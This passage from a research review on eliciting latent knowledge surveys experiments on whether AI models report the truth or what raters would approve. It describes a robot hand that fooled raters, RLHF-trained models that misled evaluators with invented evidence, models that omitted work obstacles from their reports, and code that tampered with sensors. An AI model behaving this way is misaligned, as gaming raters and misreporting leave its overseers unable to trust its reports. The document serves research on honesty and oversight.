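One response is to build world models whose variables people can inspect. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing models of both the world and the user as probabilistic programs, which combine ordinary code with probabilities. People could examine and edit the parts of these programs. The model of the user would include the user's goals and beliefs, even false ones.

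Such a program for the vault could have one variable for where the diamond is and another for where the guard thinks it is. After the swap, the first would be "robber's bag" and the second "pedestal". An engineer could connect the question "Is the diamond there?" to the first variable without training anything, and test the connection by changing each variable in turn.

Nobody could write such a program by hand for the whole world. *Research Agenda*, a post from September 2025, suggests automatically searching for the shortest program that reproduces a large, varied dataset. The post measures length in a language people can read, such as Python. A neural network with a billion parameters takes about 16 billion bits at 16 bits each, while a page of code takes about 16,000. So if the world has a simple layered structure, the shortest program should avoid large blocks of unexplained numbers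 and describe people in terms of cells, and cells in terms of molecules, in steps small enough to follow.

The post answers two objections. The first is that good world models are bound to be messy, and the post replies that people understand their own world models well enough to reason with them. The second is that symbolic AI has a long record of failure. The post attributes this to the way those systems learned, and allows any learning method as long as the result is readable. Both replies are reasonable, but the plan is at an early stage, and the author has only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into sets from which a program could learn a concept. If the world's regularities are less tidy than the author hopes, the shortest program may well contain large blocks of numbers.

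Even if the plan worked, the main objection would remain, because the named variables may not cover what users mean. A physics engine can record that an object is made of carbon and in a bag, but not that someone stole it. A programmer could add an "owner" variable, but would then need rules for loans, gifts, inheritance and fraudulent sales.

A variable's name can also imply more than the variable represents. In *Perception into Imagination*, a detector fills in the target's position from images. If someone replaced the landmark with a copy, the variable would track the copy under the same name.

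Even so, readable variables have an advantage over a latent state. If a program has no variable for ownership, users can see that by reading it, before they use it to judge whether something has been stolen. A reward head on a latent state will output a score for "stolen" whether or not the state contains any information about ownership.

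## Do trained models report what they represent or what an observer would say?

A reward head that gives "stolen" the wrong score may have had no information about ownership to work with. Or the latent state may have contained the information, and training taught the head to predict people's verdicts instead. The two failures look the same from outside, and so does deception. If a system wrongly answers that the diamond is on its pedestal, there are three possible explanations:

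- Lack of knowledge: nothing inside the system distinguishes the diamond from the fake.
- Imitation of raters: the system represents the swap, but its answer depends on what a rater would conclude.
- Deliberate deception: the system represents the swap and gives the false answer because of what the listener will then believe or do.

To tell whether a model reports what it represents or what an observer would say, researchers need a fact that they know and the rater doesn't, and a way to check whether the model has information about it. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

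### The robot hand that appeared to grasp a ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes a way to train an agent without writing down its goal. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A program finds the reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent learns to earn that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

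Another robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the raters judge depth. The ground truth was the hand's position in the simulation, which a single camera view didn't reveal.

The raters were rewarding an appearance, but this doesn't show that the robot had any model of the raters. Once the hand had moved in front of the ball by chance and the raters had approved, trial and error would make that movement more common. The robot also didn't report anything about the ball, so the example shows how training can go wrong but not what a model trained to report would learn.

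### Giving credit for what the rater believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the robot hand to introduce a possible remedy. If engineers know the rater believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can treat the rater's approval as approval of grasping.

In their model, a person values an episode ξ by its features. The true value is G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)R, where λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present and R lists how much the person likes each one. The person sees only an observation o and forms beliefs ε(o) about the features, so the feedback is Σ ε(o)R.

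Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand in front of ball". In the misleading clip the true features are (0, 1), but the rater believes they are (1, 0) and gives 1 point. Ordinary training would attribute that point to the hand's actual position. Lang and Forré's method attributes it to the grasp the rater believes happened, so a grasp is worth 1 and the value of a hand in front of the ball remains unknown. If the rater then sees a side view, recognises that the hand is only in front of the ball and gives 0, that position is worth 0, and so is the misleading clip. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if every combination of features that can occur is a linear combination of the rater's beliefs across all observations.

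The method corrects for the rater's mistake, but it needs λ(ξ), the true features of the episode in the rater's terms. The basic theory assumes that engineers have these features. For a system that simulates a vault, the direct translator is meant to provide them. Lang and Forré relax the assumption and suggest building the belief model from large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical and untested.

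In a 2024 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost. The agent learned to approach the ghost. The overseer was a program, so human carelessness can't explain the result.

### Does training on approval make answers more convincing or more correct?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that produced the robot hand, later became the standard way to train chatbots. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

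In one task, a language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The correct answers came from three to five readers who had no time limit, while 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each of the model's answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

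For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one trained on judgements of this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
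|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After training, the models cited selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests.

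The question-answering results are much weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The language model saw only about the first 480 tokens (pieces of words) of passages that average about 5,000, which was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When they reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

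They then used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

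So the models that answered questions seem mainly to have lacked knowledge. A model that can't find out the answer, and is rewarded for sounding right, will learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Wen and colleagues also found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, did no better than chance on their models' misleading outputs, though it had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in earlier work. The models' lack of knowledge may help explain this, because a probe can't find information about which answer is right if the network doesn't have it.

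The result for programs is stronger evidence that models learn to satisfy raters, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They dispute how large the effect is in standard training with paid evaluators.

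### Do strong models copy a weaker supervisor's mistakes?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human rater with a weaker AI model. This let them compare the strong model's answers with both the truth and the weaker model's mistakes.

They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

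share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 75 per cent of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90 per cent of the time, then training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90 per cent. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would be right 60 per cent of the time and recover none of the gap.

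On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even those that contradicted the supervisor, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. Training on the supervisor's labels alone worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to judging an AI's behaviour.

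The students did copy some mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, they must share mistakes on at least 10 per cent of the examples. Burns and colleagues found this kind of agreement across tasks and model sizes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but engineers can find the peak only with the correct labels. This fits the argument that predictable errors favour the human simulator more strongly as the data grow.

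Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which supports the view that capable models will generalise as intended. But Burns and colleagues warn that the comparison may be too favourable to that view. GPT-4 had never been trained to predict a small classifier's mistakes, whereas models trained on human text are constantly trained to predict what people write. The answers to many of the test questions may also have appeared in GPT-4's training data in some form.

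Training on flawed labels also made the correct answers easier to read from the network's internal activations. A weighted sum of the original model's final activations, fitted to correct labels, was right 72 per cent of the time. After the model was trained on the flawed labels, the same method was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model trained fully on correct labels. A model can therefore repeat its supervisor's errors in its answers even as the correct answers become easier to read from its activations.

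In one test, AlexNet supervised a network that had learned from unlabeled images, and the student did considerably better than AlexNet. The result extends to vision, but both networks classified still images rather than predicting how a scene would change.

### Reading the right answer when the output is wrong

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained language models to give wrong answers on cue. The models learned to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so for 21 + 14 they should reject 35 and accept 45. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

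When the network answers as Bob, it most closely resembles a system that has learned to imitate a fallible rater. Its wrong answers usually aren't due to lack of knowledge, because the same network can answer correctly as Alice. They aren't good evidence of deception either, because the network was trained directly on them.

The researchers trained probes on the network's activity while it answered as Alice. In that setting the correct answer and the network's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They differ only when the network answers as Bob, and in those cases the probes mostly matched the correct answer.

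In the hardest test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how often a probe ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three-quarters of the difference between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89 per cent.

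Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the output. So the researchers used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on trusted questions as the best probe. Varying the wording of the questions also made the truth harder to read. For one model, the average share recovered across methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

They also tried to detect false answers without working out the true ones. A program learned the usual pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case differed from that pattern. It scored up to 0.95 at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Such an alarm could be useful for a vault even if nobody could translate the system's whole description of what had happened.

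These are good results for direct translation, but the experiment favoured it. Training as Alice taught each network to produce the correct answer, and Bob's mistakes mostly followed simple rules. The conclusions of a careful observer who sees a perfect fake would be much harder to tell apart from the truth, because such an observer is right in nearly every case that engineers can check.

### Probes that pick up another speaker's opinion

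A probe trained on people's labels can learn people's mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method, contrast-consistent search, that doesn't need labels. The method looks for something inside the network that behaves like a consistent set of beliefs. For each question it computes p⁺, the probe's output when the text ends with "yes", and p⁻, the output when it ends with "no", and adjusts the probe to minimise

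[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this formula perfectly. Suppose a probe detects whether someone wrote a film review on a Tuesday. If it outputs 1 and 0 for Tuesday's reviews, and 0 and 1 for all others, both terms are zero. So the formula can't pick out the truth, and which property a probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the network's activity.

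The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Normally, the probes distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones. When the researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and many probes detected the added word instead. When they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

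In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of other texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search still gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

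The third experiment comes closest to the human simulator, because its probes found what a particular person would say even though nobody had said it. The second is weaker evidence because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, its probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

Mallen and colleagues' results fit this picture. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they trained it only on Alice's easy ones, but 15 per cent when they trained it on everyone's questions, perhaps because Bob's answers gave it a second consistent pattern to find. Adding more tests of consistency may not help much, because the vault owner's beliefs about the diamond are perfectly consistent even when a good enough fake makes them wrong. A probe trained on correct labels did well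 in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but such labels don't exist for questions that people can't answer.

### Models that describe another model's activity

Each probe is trained to detect one kind of information, and several newer methods aim to extract information that no probe has been trained to detect. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, but the researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. They knew the correct answer, so they could check their results. But because they had trained the model to keep the secret, the experiment tests ways of uncovering information, not whether models start hiding things on their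 own.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about the activity of another. They gave the target model a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, followed by an ordinary user message. They then copied activity from a middle layer of the target into the first layer of a second copy, the decoder, and trained the decoder to answer questions such as how the assistant would speak. They often left out the activity produced by the instruction, so that the decoder couldn't recover the instruction directly. The training set had 16,732 examples.

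In one case, the target was instructed to act as the mathematician Claude Shannon, and it wrote a sentence about a codebreaker. A reader might equally guess Alan Turing. The decoder received only the target's activity from the user's message, but when the researchers asked for the character's most famous discovery, it answered "information theory". Overall, the decoder was 10.8 percentage points better at uncovering hidden instructions than GPT-4, which received the user's message and the reply. So the decoder used information that an observer of the conversation didn't have, as a direct translator must.

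*Split Personality Training* (2026) lists Activation Oracles, from the same year, as another system that trains a decoder. The paper instead trains a second persona inside the model, which can draw directly on the model's internal states. It cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

All these systems are reporters in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and engineers train them on questions with known answers. Pan and colleagues took their training answers from another language model that was told the hidden instruction. On a question that nobody can check, a decoder might still translate what the model represents, or it might give the answer that a well-informed person would find most likely, and a language model is well suited to doing either.

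### Why did the newest models leave out obstacles?

Companies now test models for honest reporting before releasing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests for deception about coding work and for what a model tells users when its search tool is broken. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

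Testers can be certain that a file is missing, so the ground truth here is better than in most studies of human approval. The effect of the instructions also makes lack of knowledge an unlikely explanation in most cases, because telling a model to mention obstacles doesn't tell it that a particular file is missing. A model might still lose track of an obstacle during a long task, and the instructions could help by making it check.

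The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. If raters preferred reports that sounded complete and seldom checked them, training would have favoured leaving obstacles out, whether or not the model represented the effect on the reader. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't establish an intention to mislead. A model that omits an obstacle only when the user can't discover it would be better evidence of intent.

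### A diamond in a Python list

Nearly all of these experiments concern language models that answer questions about text or report on their own work. They show that a network's output can differ from what its internal activity contains, and this could happen in a world model too. But a world model trained to predict video may have lost the relevant fact altogether, as the networks trained on Othello moves lost parts of the board. The robot hand experiment involved a physical scene but had no reporter to test.

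The closest match to the SmartVault is one of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The vault is a list in a short Python program that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. The diamond is safe if it is still in the list at the end, which the researchers can check by running the program.

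In one example, the protector adds a hard rock and rewrites the vault's functions so that they always report a diamond's shine and print a diamond's name. The robber then removes the diamond, and all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

A small language model learned to predict the measurements from the code very well. Like the SmartVault's predictor, it had to work out what the sensors would show after a series of actions. The researchers had 5,000 trusted programs, in which nobody tampered successfully, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In the trusted programs, "the diamond is there" and "all the sensors show it" were always both true or both false, so a classifier trained on them could learn either. The researchers tested whether the classifier would score real diamonds above successful fakes.

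The most distinctive method used failed tampering to look for successful tampering. In 15 per cent of the untrusted programs, the sensors disagreed, which suggests that tampering had fooled only some of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these cases, then applied it to programs where every sensor was positive. These included the 10 per cent of untrusted programs in which tampering had fooled every sensor.

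This probe and three other methods beat the simple alternatives on the vault. Roger and colleagues write in one passage that these methods came close to a probe trained on the true state of the list, and in another that they didn't. The methods did worse on the other datasets. On stories about AI systems with a profit target, where GPT-4's opinion of what happened served as the ground truth, the best method was far from perfect. On judging whether programs were correct, nothing clearly beat the simplest methods. That dataset contained no strong evidence of failed tampering, but the researchers weren't sure whether this was the reason.

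The vault experiment is good evidence that a predictor of sensor readings can contain usable information about what the sensors are supposed to measure. But the researchers wrote the tampering themselves, and no AI was searching for tricks that the detector would miss. Better tampering would also leave less evidence. Suppose someone has removed the diamond and tries to fool three sensors independently. If each attempt works 70 per cent of the time, all three succeed in 34 per cent of cases and only one or two succeed in 63 per cent, which leaves nearly two partial failures to learn from for every complete success. If each attempt works 99 per cent of the time, all three succeed in 97 per cent of cases and the sensors disagree in only 3 per cent.
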